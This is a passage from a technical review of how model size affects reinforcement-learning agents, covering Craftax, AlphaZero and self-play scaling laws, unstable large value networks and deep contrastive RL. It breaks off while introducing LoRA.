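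The Craftax agent earned 54.0 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6 per cent for the previous best, though *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) gives 18 per cent for the earlier agent. The new agent also trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion, so size alone can't explain the improvement. Its training compute works out to about 74 million operations per frame. At six operations per parameter, that corresponds to a network of about 12 million parameters. A compute-optimal text model with the same compute budget would be more than 20 times as large. The best network for a demanding RL task is therefore still small in 2026, even though its size grows with compute at nearly the rate found for text.

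Neither Hilton's team nor Zheng's varied the sparsity of the reward. Each game kept the same scoring rules at every network size, so no run compared, say, StarPilot agents that received points for each enemy with agents that received the same total at the end. Hilton and colleagues leave sparsity and noise for future work, and note that these factors could affect the exponent as well as the coefficient if they change during training. Cobbe and colleagues tested an extreme case. They picked one difficult level from each of eight Procgen games, including CoinRun. An agent acting at random almost never finds a reward in these levels, and their standard agent still had a return of zero in all eight after 200 million steps. It had no success to learn from, so a larger network would presumably have done no better.

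### When a smaller network wins

The otherwise smooth trend in Craftax briefly reverses at small budgets. When Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes in this range, the larger network was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵.

They trace this to the rules of the game. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down. On the first floor the way down is always open, so fighting earns points but isn't necessary. The entrance to the dungeon is in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone, and reaching it is harder to learn than fighting. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of both sizes improved mainly by fighting better and rarely entered the dungeon. By 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it and had largely stopped fighting on the way.

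The agents had swapped one skill for another instead of adding to their skills. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that such a swap needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network has the advantage because it processes more frames with the same compute. The record of which achievements the agents completed fits this conjecture. Matthews and colleagues had seen the opposite conflict while designing the game. When every achievement was worth one point, agents that entered the dungeon soon died and learned to stay out, so harder achievements now earn more.

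Zheng and colleagues liken the pattern to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues identified in *Ray Interference* (2019). In the paper's very simple setting, an agent sees one of several situations and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the matching action. Two conditions together cause the problem. The agent uses shared parameters across situations, so learning the right action for one can make the right action for another less likely. The agent also learns only from what it does, so a situation it handles badly gives it few successes to learn from.

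Let J be the probability that the agent takes the right action in one situation. The learning update towards that action is proportional to J·(1 − J) when the agent learns from rewards, and to 1 − J when it learns from correct labels. The update from rewards is therefore half as large at J = 0.5 and a hundredth as large at J = 0.01. If progress in one situation lowers J in another, learning in the second almost stops until the agent has finished learning the first, and performance plateaus. In runs with eight situations, Schaul and colleagues saw several plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

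The plateaus disappeared when the agent was trained on correct labels instead of rewards, and also when it learned from rewards but had a separate network for each situation. They therefore come from the combination of scarce successes and shared parameters, and counting reward bits alone would leave out the effect of sharing parameters.

In Craftax the reversal was temporary, and the law fitted to larger budgets predicted the best size at 10¹⁸ operations to within 3 per cent. An experimenter who stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations would have seen the larger network do worse and might well have concluded that extra parameters were useless in this game. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment, because the way an environment's rewards compete affects how agents learn.

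## How does model size pay off in self-play with search?

AlphaZero starts from random parameters, like the agents that learned Procgen and Craftax, and its only reward is the result of a finished game. But it also searches ahead before every move, and the search gives its network a second, much denser signal. So AlphaZero isn't a clear example of learning from very few bits, although Millidge cites it as an example of classical RL with a tiny network.

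### What AlphaZero learns from

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) trains a network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The simulations favour moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have gone well so far or that the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that start with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because the search has examined the opponent's replies.

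The program chooses its moves from π, plays both sides to the end of the game and gets the result z from the rules. For every position in the game, training then reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls v towards the actual result, and the second pulls p towards the search's probabilities. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games.

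A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Because the program plays itself, the two sides are evenly matched and the result stays fairly uncertain. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games supplied at most 70 million bits. Go games have only two results, so its 21 million Go games supplied at most 21 million bits.

The search adds a training signal at every position, with a loss of the same form as in next-token prediction. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities p of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the search uses shares π of 20, 20 and 60 per cent of its simulations on them. The network's error relative to the search is Σ π log₂(π/p), or 1.1 bits. If the average error were only a tenth of that, a game of 80 positions would still provide about 9 bits, several times as much as the game's result provides.

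Little of this information comes from outside the program. The search combines the rules with the network's own estimates, and it gets true results only from simulations that reach the end of a game. Even those results follow from the rules, so a computer with unlimited time could work out perfect play in chess from the rules alone. The network stores the results of very long calculations, which a count of outside bits doesn't include. The rules fit on a few pages, so if outside information determined the useful size of a network, some tens of thousands of parameters would be enough for chess.

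*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) shows how much search improves on the network's first choice. A network with 6.3 million parameters was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000, measured against the chess program Stockfish 13. Braun also tried a controller that saved compute by searching some positions much less. Its targets agreed better with a deep search than targets from uniform searches using the same average compute, but networks trained on them ended up about 60 to 100 points weaker. Braun suggests that the shallow searches mostly repeated what the network already predicted, and so taught it little.

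Training on more detailed game results also helps. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the open-source program KataGo, calls the result of a Go game "noisy and binary". KataGo's network therefore also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each of the 361 points on the board. These extra targets made learning noticeably more efficient, even though the rules of Go already determined them.

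### Strength and network size

In the first scaling study of self-play, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

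Jones also found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. A trained network evidently stores conclusions that the program would otherwise have to find by searching. But Jones varied width, depth and training length together and took the best agent at each compute budget, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

Neumann and Gros isolated the effect of model size. They trained agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles on a board whose quarters rotate. The networks' layers were 4 to 256 units wide, or roughly 600 to 230,000 parameters for Connect Four. They trained each network with six random seeds, then played the agents against one another in pools of 1,326 for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

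They gave each player i a strength γᵢ, defined so that its expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ), with a draw counting as half a win. With enough training, strength grew as a power of the number of parameters N. For Connect Four the exponent was 0.88, so the expected score is

1 / (1 + (Nⱼ/Nᵢ)^0.88).

A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent is 2^0.88, or 1.84, times as strong, so its expected score is 65 per cent. With ten times as many parameters, its expected score would be 88 per cent.

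They also measured how the strength of the best agents grew with training compute, C. If strength grows as N^0.88 with ample compute and as C^0.55 when the model size, N, is optimal, then the optimal size should grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The best sizes they observed fitted this prediction well.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength as a function of parameters | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
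| Strength as a function of compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best size as a function of compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The figures for Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, are less reliable because the largest networks failed to train properly. In the other two games, the best network size grows about 17-fold when compute grows 100-fold, compared with 10-fold for text. But Neumann and Gros deliberately did little tuning, and they warn that tuning could change the exponents, as it did for language models.

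The larger networks also played better after training on the same number of positions. This is close to a test of Millidge's claim, but it doesn't hold the quality of the training data fixed. Each agent generates its own data, and a larger network's search produces better targets.

The experiment also provides little evidence about networks with capacity to spare. Judging by the training settings, each Connect Four agent trained on about 65 million positions from 2.6 million games, whose results contain up to 4 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the largest network could store less than half a million bits. By the storage argument, every network was therefore still small enough to benefit from more parameters. The gains stopped instead because the largest agents already played almost perfectly.

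### Were DeepMind's networks too small?

AlphaZero used 20 residual blocks for Go, chess and shogi, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output is added to its input. With 256 filters in each layer, 20 blocks have about 24 million parameters.

Neumann and Gros extended their line for the best network size to the amount of compute DeepMind used, and found that the networks in AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero were much smaller than the line predicts. If the scaling law holds for these programs, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better after the same amount of training compute. The published training curves offer some support, because both programs improved very little late in training. By the scaling law, that late compute would have been better used to train a larger network for less time.

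This is a very long extrapolation, though, from networks with at most a few hundred thousand parameters playing simple games. AlphaZero's training used around a million times as much compute as the largest Connect Four runs. Neumann and Gros caution that Go, chess and shogi have larger boards and many more possible moves, and that DeepMind used a different architecture. The line for Oware also puts DeepMind's networks below the best size, but by much less.

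The difference in architecture may account for most of the gap. Neumann and Gros used fully connected networks, which use each parameter once per pass. AlphaZero's convolutional network uses each parameter about 361 times on a Go board. Hilton and colleagues recommend counting operations per pass for such comparisons, and by that measure AlphaZero's Go network is large enough to close a hundredfold gap.

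DeepMind also had a practical reason to keep the network small. A larger network makes each evaluation slower, and AlphaZero needs up to 800 evaluations to produce the training target for a single position. A language model needs one pass through the network to predict a token in training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's AI chips) to generate games and only 64 second-generation ones to train the network.

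The same trade-off applies during play, when a slower network runs fewer simulations in the time allowed. Neumann and Gros tested this by giving fully trained Connect Four agents equal compute per move. Larger networks did better up to a certain size, beyond which the loss of search outweighed the better evaluations. That size was larger when the agents had more compute per move. The best network for a match can therefore be smaller than the best one for learning, however many bits the training signal carries.

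### Larger networks for chess and Go

Developers of open-source programs have since moved to larger networks. KataGo's current public run, in which volunteers' computers generate the games, has produced 106 million games and 5.4 billion training positions since 2020. Its 2023 network has 18 blocks and 384 channels (the features computed at each point of the board). For the same type of block, the number of parameters grows roughly as blocks times channels squared. By that measure, the network added in May 2024, with 28 blocks and 512 channels, is about 2.8 times as large as the 2023 one, and a network added in April 2026, with 40 blocks and 768 channels, is about nine times as large as the 2023 one.

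According to KataGo's training page, ratings favour larger networks when every network gets the same number of simulations. Each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that takes twice as long per position has to be that much stronger at equal simulations to match the faster one at equal time. The page says the 28-block network should still beat the 18-block one with equal time. This is better evidence for the value of size than the ratings are, although it rests on informal tests.

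*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examined a network with about 109 million parameters from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network with 191 million parameters, about eight times as many as AlphaZero had. Versions of Leela with this kind of network won several top computer chess tournaments in which Stockfish also played. However, the newer network learned by imitating Leela, so its training signal was denser than that of self-play. It is also thousands of times smaller than the estimated size of GPT-4.

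Changes in architecture make it hard to say how much of the progress comes from size. *Lc0 Blog Post*, a chess forum post by smatovic, quotes the Leela team's February 2024 report that its best transformer, the type of network used in language models, was nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than its best convolutional network. The transformer had fewer parameters and needed less computation. KataGo's developers switched to transformers in 2026 and describe them as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks.

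A small network can also become strong with limited compute. Braun's 6.3-million-parameter network reached its rating of 3,251 after two and a half days of training on eight GPUs. Braun began with a smaller network, because faster searches produce more games while the program is still learning the basics, and switched to the larger one as progress slowed. A short attempt to continue with a still larger network brought no clear gain, but it was too short to show that the signal was exhausted.

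### Common positions and forgotten openings

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tried to explain why strength follows a power law in network size by looking at how often positions occur. If every position allows b moves and players choose at random, there are b positions after one move, each reached in 1/b of the games, and b² after two moves, each reached in 1/b². A position's frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its rank in a list from most to least common. Words in a language follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. In the games of trained Connect Four and Pentago agents, frequency fell as 1/rank^α, with α about 0.8 to 1.0.

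According to one theory of language models, a network learns the most common things first and needs a fixed amount of capacity for each, so a larger network also learns rarer things. The Connect Four agents partly fitted this theory. Larger networks were more accurate, and estimates were most accurate for the most common positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by exhaustive search. But the error rose smoothly as positions became rarer, whereas the theory predicts a sharp jump where a network's capacity runs out. The rise was probably smooth because positions have a lot in common and a network doesn't learn each one separately.

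If this account is right, parameters serve partly as storage. The number of useful parameters then depends on how many different situations matter in the game, and the number of bits in each result doesn't determine that.

In Oware and checkers, strength grew with network size only up to a point, beyond which larger networks played worse. Both games remove pieces until few are left, so the same endgame positions recur often enough to be among the most common. Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks evaluated these late positions better but early positions worse. During training, the largest network's error on early positions fell and then rose, which suggests that it learned the openings and then forgot them.

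They propose that the cause is a difference in how stable the targets are. As an agent improves, the usual result from an opening position changes. A position that leads to a draw between two beginners might lead to a win for one side between two experts. But a position with three seeds left has nearly the same result whoever is playing. Large networks can fit many of these late positions, whose targets stay fixed, and may lose what they had learned about the openings as those targets change.

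This mechanism is a hypothesis. Removing the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware, and the pattern in checkers was harder to see. In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros had blamed Oware's input format, which uses whole numbers instead of the zeros and ones used in the other games. They had seen similar failures in a toy problem, where large networks trained well once each new network had to beat the current one before it could generate games. Under either explanation, a shortage of bits would not explain why the smaller networks, learning from the same kind of results and searches, played better.

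## Were reinforcement-learning networks kept small by scarce signal or by unstable training?

As with the large Oware networks, a larger network makes the agent worse in many RL methods, and researchers usually blame unstable training. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, write that networks for standard control tasks remain small partly because simply enlarging them often makes training diverge. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, put the traditional size of a value network at about a million parameters. The older methods in their tests also did best at around that size, so practitioners had a good reason to keep networks that small.

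Two kinds of experiment can help distinguish unstable training from scarce signal. One improves the training method while keeping the rewards the same, in which case larger networks should help only if unstable training was the problem. The other gives the agent a denser signal, in which case larger networks should help only if signal was scarce, unless the denser signal also stabilizes training.

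Both explanations could be true at different sizes. Unstable training might limit networks to a million parameters, and if that were fixed, scarce signal might limit them to a hundred million. So if larger networks perform better once training is stabilised, this shows only that signal was not the limit at the sizes tested.

How large networks fail is also a clue to the cause. If extra parameters are merely wasted, as Millidge proposes, performance should level off as the network grows. A drop in performance would mean that the extra parameters do harm, through either instability or the kind of overfitting that worried Hinton.

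### Why large value networks fail

Most of the experiments use value-based RL. The network learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives a reward r and ends up in situation s′. Training then reduces

(r + γ · Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))².

Here a′ is the agent's next action, Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the same network, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

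For example, suppose the network estimates 10 for the current situation. The agent gets a reward of 1, and the older copy estimates 12 for the next situation. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12, or 12.88, so training raises the estimate of 10 towards 12.88. If the 12 was too high, the error spreads to the earlier situation, and the next copy of the network spreads it further. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate. A photograph's label doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same however badly the network does.

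In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) measured the damage by training one algorithm, BRO, with three network designs on tasks where an agent controls a simulated dog. The plain design is an ordinary stack of layers. The spectral design limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input. Their design, BroNet, uses layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range, and residual connections like those in AlphaZero's network.

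| | BroNet | Spectral | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 764 | 74 | 167 |
| Average estimate of future reward | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| Average TD error | 0.38 | 43,000 | 60 million |

The agent with the plain network finished at 167 points per episode, but its estimates of future reward averaged 120,000 during training. All three agents had the same tasks and reward rules, so a lack of reward information can't explain errors that large.

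Some of a large network's parameters can also become useless during training. In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that more and more units become inactive as an RL agent learns. An inactive unit outputs almost nothing for any input, so the network's effective size shrinks. The remaining units may also be so specialised to early targets that they can't fit later ones, which matters in RL because the targets keep changing. One remedy is to periodically reset all the parameters and retrain the network on stored experience.

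Obando-Ceron and colleagues also mention a finding that researchers could delete 95 per cent of a network's parameters before training it on recorded experience, with no loss of performance. This finding alone doesn't show why those parameters weren't needed. The rewards may have provided too little signal to train them, or the training method may have been unable to use them.

### Better training with the same rewards

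Obando-Ceron and colleagues enlarged Rainbow, a value-based agent, in two ways and tested it on 20 Atari games, with 200 million steps of play and five random seeds per game. When they made the second-to-last layer eight times as wide, the score fell by around 40 per cent. They then replaced the layer with a soft mixture of experts, in which several small networks each process a different weighted average of the regions of the image. Going from one expert to eight raised the score by 20 per cent. The wider network and the eight-expert network had roughly the same number of parameters and learned from the same kind of rewards.

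When the researchers shrank the experts until all eight together had about as many parameters as the original layer, Rainbow did just as well. Most of the mixture's benefit therefore came from dividing the layer up, which suggests that Rainbow made little use of the extra parameters. The study shows that a large layer doesn't have to hurt performance, but it provides much weaker evidence that a large layer improves it.

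The loss function can also make a difference. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, replaced the squared error with the kind of loss that language models use. Instead of a single number, the network outputs a probability for each of a set of possible values z₁, z₂ and so on, and its estimate is the average

Q = Σ pᵢ zᵢ.

A target of 12.88 becomes a bell-shaped histogram centred on 12.88 and spread over about six neighbouring values. Training then raises the probabilities of those values, just as next-token prediction raises the probability of the correct token. The target number determines the histogram, so the new loss adds no information about the reward.

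With the classification loss, larger networks did better. In one test, a single agent learned 63 variants of the game *Asteroids* over 15 billion frames, with networks of up to 44 million parameters. As networks grew beyond a medium size, performance got much worse with the squared error but improved slightly with the classification loss. In another test, a single network learned 40 Atari games from recordings of other agents' play. With the squared error, the larger two of three network sizes did little better than the smallest, but with the classification loss performance kept improving up to the largest, which had 80 million parameters. The classification loss didn't change the benefit of size in agents with mixtures of experts, where it raised scores by about 30 per cent regardless of the number of experts.

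Farebrother and colleagues traced part of the advantage to noise. When they added random amounts to the recorded rewards, performance fell less with the classification loss than with squared error. Atari games are normally set to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, and without this randomness the two losses did about equally well. These results make it harder to separate scarce signal from unstable training as explanations, because noise is a flaw in the signal, and a loss that is less affected by noise gets more usable information from the same rewards.

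Other researchers changed only the design of the network. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, used SAC, a popular method for controlling simulated robots. It trains two kinds of network: a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which chooses actions. On three humanoid tasks, they widened both from a total of 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. Plain networks got steadily worse. Networks of the SimBa design, which normalises the inputs and builds each layer's output x from the previous one as

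xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + MLP(LayerNorm(xₗ)),

got steadily better. MLP stands for a small stack of ordinary layers. If these layers contribute nothing, the input passes through unchanged, so the network can start with something close to a simple linear function and add complications only where they help.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this preference for simple functions rather than to stability. They generated random, untrained networks of each design and measured how jagged their outputs were. Designs with smoother outputs gained more from extra width. If this explanation is right, large plain networks failed partly by overfitting. That would support Hinton's worry about oversized networks but not the idea that the solution is a small one, since the SimBa networks had many more parameters and still learned more from the same tasks.

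Nauman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, training more than 15,000 agents. They compared critics of 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, each at several replay ratios (the number of training updates per step of experience). Performance rose strongly with critic size up to about 5 million parameters, then levelled off. A critic with 26 million parameters and one update per step clearly beat a small critic with 15 updates per step, in a third of the time.

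In their tests, BroNet worked poorly in plain SAC, without BRO's other changes such as resets and more optimistic exploration. Lee and colleagues found that BroNet did improve with size in SAC, but they normalised the inputs for every design. Details of the training method can therefore determine whether an experiment shows any benefit from size.

Enlarging the actor has helped much less than enlarging the critic in both studies. More recently, *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports no large gains from enlarging the actor alone. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that larger networks help more when the signal is dense. The actor in SAC learns from the critic, which can score any action in any stored situation, so the actor's signal is much denser than the reward itself.

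### Larger networks produce better targets

The earlier *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that the data and compute requirements of value-based RL follow predictable trends, but did not determine the best network size. Fu and colleagues added network size to the analysis, using BRO and a successor to SimBa on simulated robots. They varied the critic's width from 256 to 4,096 units, along with the batch size and the number of updates per step.

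Fu and colleagues found that small networks could be less stable than large ones. With a small critic, a larger batch reduced the TD error on the training data but often raised it on held-out data. Large critics could use much larger batches before their held-out error rose. Fu and colleagues think that a small network has to use the same features for many different situations, so improving its estimate for one situation disturbs its estimates for others. Some of those estimates then become training targets, and a larger batch makes the network fit the bad targets more closely. A larger network can reduce this interference by using different features for different situations.

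To test this, they trained a second critic alongside the main one. This passive critic learned to match the main critic's targets but had no part in producing them. When the main critic was small, even a large passive critic had high errors on held-out data. When the main critic was large, a passive critic a quarter as wide could match its targets quite well. The extra parameters therefore helped mainly in producing good targets, and much less in storing them.

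This is a problem for Millidge's comparison of the reward to a trickle of water into a cave. In value-based RL, the network turns rewards into its own training targets, so a larger network can improve the signal it learns from. The number of reward bits stays the same, but the agent makes better use of them.

Fu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the amount of experience an agent needs to reach a given return:

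D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (c/N)^β.

N is the size of the network, σ the number of updates per step, and the other letters are constants for each task. A larger network needs less experience, but no network needs less than D_min. Compute is proportional to σ · N · D. For a fixed allowance of experience D, compute is lowest where

α(a/σ)^α = β(c/N)^β,

and solving for the network size gives

N = c · [(α + β) / (α(D − D_min))]^(1/β).

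As the allowance D shrinks towards D_min, the best network size N grows, so an agent that has to reach the same return with less experience should have a larger network. This contradicts the idea that less feedback always calls for a smaller network. The formula applies only above D_min and assumes that the extra compute is available. It fits the experiments fairly well, with an average error of 10 per cent on the settings used for fitting and 18 per cent on settings beyond that range.

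The best batch size differed by a factor of about 40 between small and large networks when agents made eight updates per step. Agents needed about 50 per cent more experience when the batch was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the best size. A researcher who tuned the batch size on a small network and then enlarged only the network would underestimate the benefit of a larger network. Poorly matched settings had similarly distorted the early scaling laws for text.

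### A test with fixed data

In all the online experiments, a better training method also changes the signal, because a better agent reaches new situations and collects more useful experience. Offline RL avoids this problem by training every agent on one fixed set of recordings.

Dong and colleagues used offline RL to train critics with 0.4 million to 26 million parameters on 25 simulated manipulation tasks. Each critic was a transformer that treated each number in its input as a token and used attention weights to set how much each token drew on the others. On five tasks with two cubes, enlarging an ordinary transformer reduced the success rate from 46 per cent to 6 per cent.

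They found that the attention weights in the larger networks had concentrated on a handful of tokens. One can measure this by the entropy of the weights A₁, A₂ and so on,

H = −Σ Aⱼ log₂ Aⱼ.

The entropy is 5 bits if a token draws equally on 32 others, and zero if it draws on only one. As the networks grew, the entropy fell, and small changes in a situation began to cause large jumps in the estimated value.

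The TQL method adds a term to the loss that pushes each layer's entropy towards a chosen target. With this term, average performance over the 25 tasks rose by 43 per cent from the smallest critic to the largest. Earlier methods got 10.6 per cent worse on average over the same range. TQL also labels tokens as describing either the situation or the action, but the labels alone can't explain the improvement, because performance dropped sharply when Dong and colleagues removed only the entropy term from the largest network.

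This experiment separates the two explanations better than the others. Every network had the same recordings and rewards, and the entropy term depends only on the network's attention weights, so it adds no information about the task. Large transformers with the entropy term learned more than small ones from the same data, so a shortage of signal can't explain why the large ordinary transformers failed. The 40-game Atari experiment by Farebrother and colleagues, which also used fixed recordings, supports the same conclusion.

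Dong and colleagues used only three random seeds, and scores on some tasks varied widely between them. Their largest network was still small by the standards of language models. Better training also didn't help on every task. TQL's success rate was zero on three of the five tasks with three cubes, as it was for nearly every other method. The recordings for those tasks may have contained too little useful information for any of the methods, or the tasks may have been too hard for another reason.

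### Networks with a thousand layers

Wang and colleagues took the other approach and gave the agent a denser signal. They noted how little feedback RL provides per parameter and turned to contrastive RL, which trains an agent to reach goals without a reward. The critic receives a situation and an action from one recorded attempt, along with a set of possible later situations. One of these came later in the same attempt, and the others come from different attempts. The critic learns to pick out the right one. The actor then learns to choose actions that the critic predicts will lead to the goal.

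Picking the right example from a batch of 512 provides up to log₂ 512, or 9, bits. An ordinary reward in these tasks is 1 when the agent is close to the goal and 0 otherwise, so an agent that never gets close learns almost nothing from it. The contrastive task provides information even when the agent misses the goal, because every attempt still reaches some state.

Wang and colleagues compared networks with 4 layers, the usual number, and 64 layers on ten tasks. The scores below are the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal:

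| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object with a robot arm (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Ant robot in the hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Ant robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid robot | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid robot in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The paper summarises the gains as 2-fold to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network almost always failed, so they reflect the low starting point more than the final level of skill. Behaviour also changed markedly. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. One with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall in a maze. Performance in that maze was still improving at 1,024 layers, although the actor had to stay at 512 because the loss of a deeper actor exploded at the start of training.

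These networks are deep but not especially large. Wang and colleagues count about 2 million parameters in a network with 32 layers of 256 units. By the same count, 64 layers have about 4 million and 1,024 layers about 67 million. A 4-layer network with 2,048 units per layer has about 35 million parameters, yet it did worse than an 8-layer network with 256 units per layer and only about half a million parameters. Adding layers helped much more than adding parameters, so the study is better evidence about depth than about model size.

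**Depth did not help agents that learned from reward.** Wang and colleagues also deepened SAC and TD3, which learn from TD targets, and found that going beyond four layers either didn't help or hurt performance. The trouble seems to lie at least partly in learning from TD targets, and not only in sparse signal. Some of these agents counted whatever they achieved as their goal, the technique with which Abbeel had answered LeCun's cake analogy. This makes the reward much less sparse, but depth still didn't help.

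This comparison isn't conclusive. Layer normalisation, residual connections and a smoother activation function were all essential to the success of deep contrastive networks, and the paper doesn't specify whether the deepened SAC and TD3 agents had them too. SAC benefits from width in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, so it can gain from size even if it doesn't gain from depth. In two of the humanoid mazes, the 64-layer contrastive agent did no better in the end than SAC with a network of ordinary size.

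Contrastive RL differs from SAC in more than the density of its signal. It learns from a record of which situations came later in an attempt, so the network's own errors can't corrupt the answers, as they can with TD targets. Its loss is a form of classification, which Farebrother and colleagues had found to help large networks even when the information stayed the same. The agents also had between 100 million and 400 million steps of experience, compared with about a million in most of the tests by Nauman and colleagues. Any of these differences could have contributed to the benefit of depth.

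In offline RL, a dense signal did not ensure that deeper networks performed better. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive networks on fixed recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and improved it slightly in the third. Plain imitation, which supplies the correct action at every step, also did not benefit from depth in one of their offline tests.

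Another of their experiments helps explain why experience matters so much. One agent, the collector, explored the environment, while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from its recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The contrastive task provided up to 9 bits per example in each case, but the shallow collector had rarely visited the parts of the environment that mattered. Signal was therefore scarce in a different sense, since few of the many bits in its recordings were about how to reach the goal.

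Other methods that make the signal denser also make the training targets more stable, so a benefit from size under these methods would fit both explanations. DreamerV3, a general-purpose RL agent, learns to predict its own observations as well as its rewards, which gives its network a detailed target at every step. Those targets come from the environment, so they are more stable than TD targets. Wang and colleagues list distillation, which DeepMind's AdA agent uses, as another promising way to train larger RL networks. In distillation, a network learns to imitate a trained teacher, which provides a full set of action probabilities at each step. If the teacher no longer changes, those targets are also fixed.

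### How far stable training takes size

The experiments with unchanged rewards make instability the better explanation for why value networks had about a million parameters rather than ten or twenty million. They apply less directly to policy-gradient methods, where larger networks had often helped without special remedies, as in the Procgen experiments by Cobbe and colleagues. Good design may still matter for these methods, since Zheng and colleagues, who found that the best network size grows steadily with compute, used layer normalisation throughout their networks.

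Some RL networks are probably small because the task is easy. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. With one control method, three layers of 256 units were enough. Two layers slowed learning, and adding a fourth layer or widening the layers didn't help. With another control method, a fourth layer helped slightly.

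Larger networks can help more on harder tasks, but the gains found so far stop at sizes far below those of language models. In the tests by Nauman and colleagues, the benefit levelled off at about 5 million parameters after a million steps of experience. If each reward supplied two or three useful bits, the agents received 2 to 3 million bits, which 1 to 1.5 million parameters could store at 2 bits each. Extra parameters thus kept helping somewhat beyond the number needed to store the signal. The benefit may have levelled off because the agents had used up the available signal, but BRO was also close to the best possible performance on some of the hardest tasks, which left less room for improvement.

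The amount of experience seems to matter too. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found no real difference between their network designs after 100,000 interactions, but the mixtures of experts were ahead after 50 million steps. In the studies by Farebrother and colleagues, the largest network that clearly benefited had 80 million parameters and learned from recordings of 40 games. These results fit the idea that plentiful and varied experience makes larger networks useful, although none of these studies varied the amount of experience and the stability of training together.

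Even a network with 80 million parameters is more than ten thousand times smaller than GPT-4's estimated size. Unstable training can't explain the whole gap, because the fixes that made larger networks perform better have increased the useful size of these networks by a factor of perhaps five to a hundred. The rest could come from scarce signal, narrow tasks or training budgets far smaller than those of language models, but none of these experiments used networks large enough to tell.

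## How many parameters must change when a language model is trained on rewards?

Pretrained language models are far larger than the networks in those experiments, and researchers have measured how much of such a model must change for it to learn from rewards. LoRA makes this easy to test because its rank sets the number of trainable parameters.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and replaces it with

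W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

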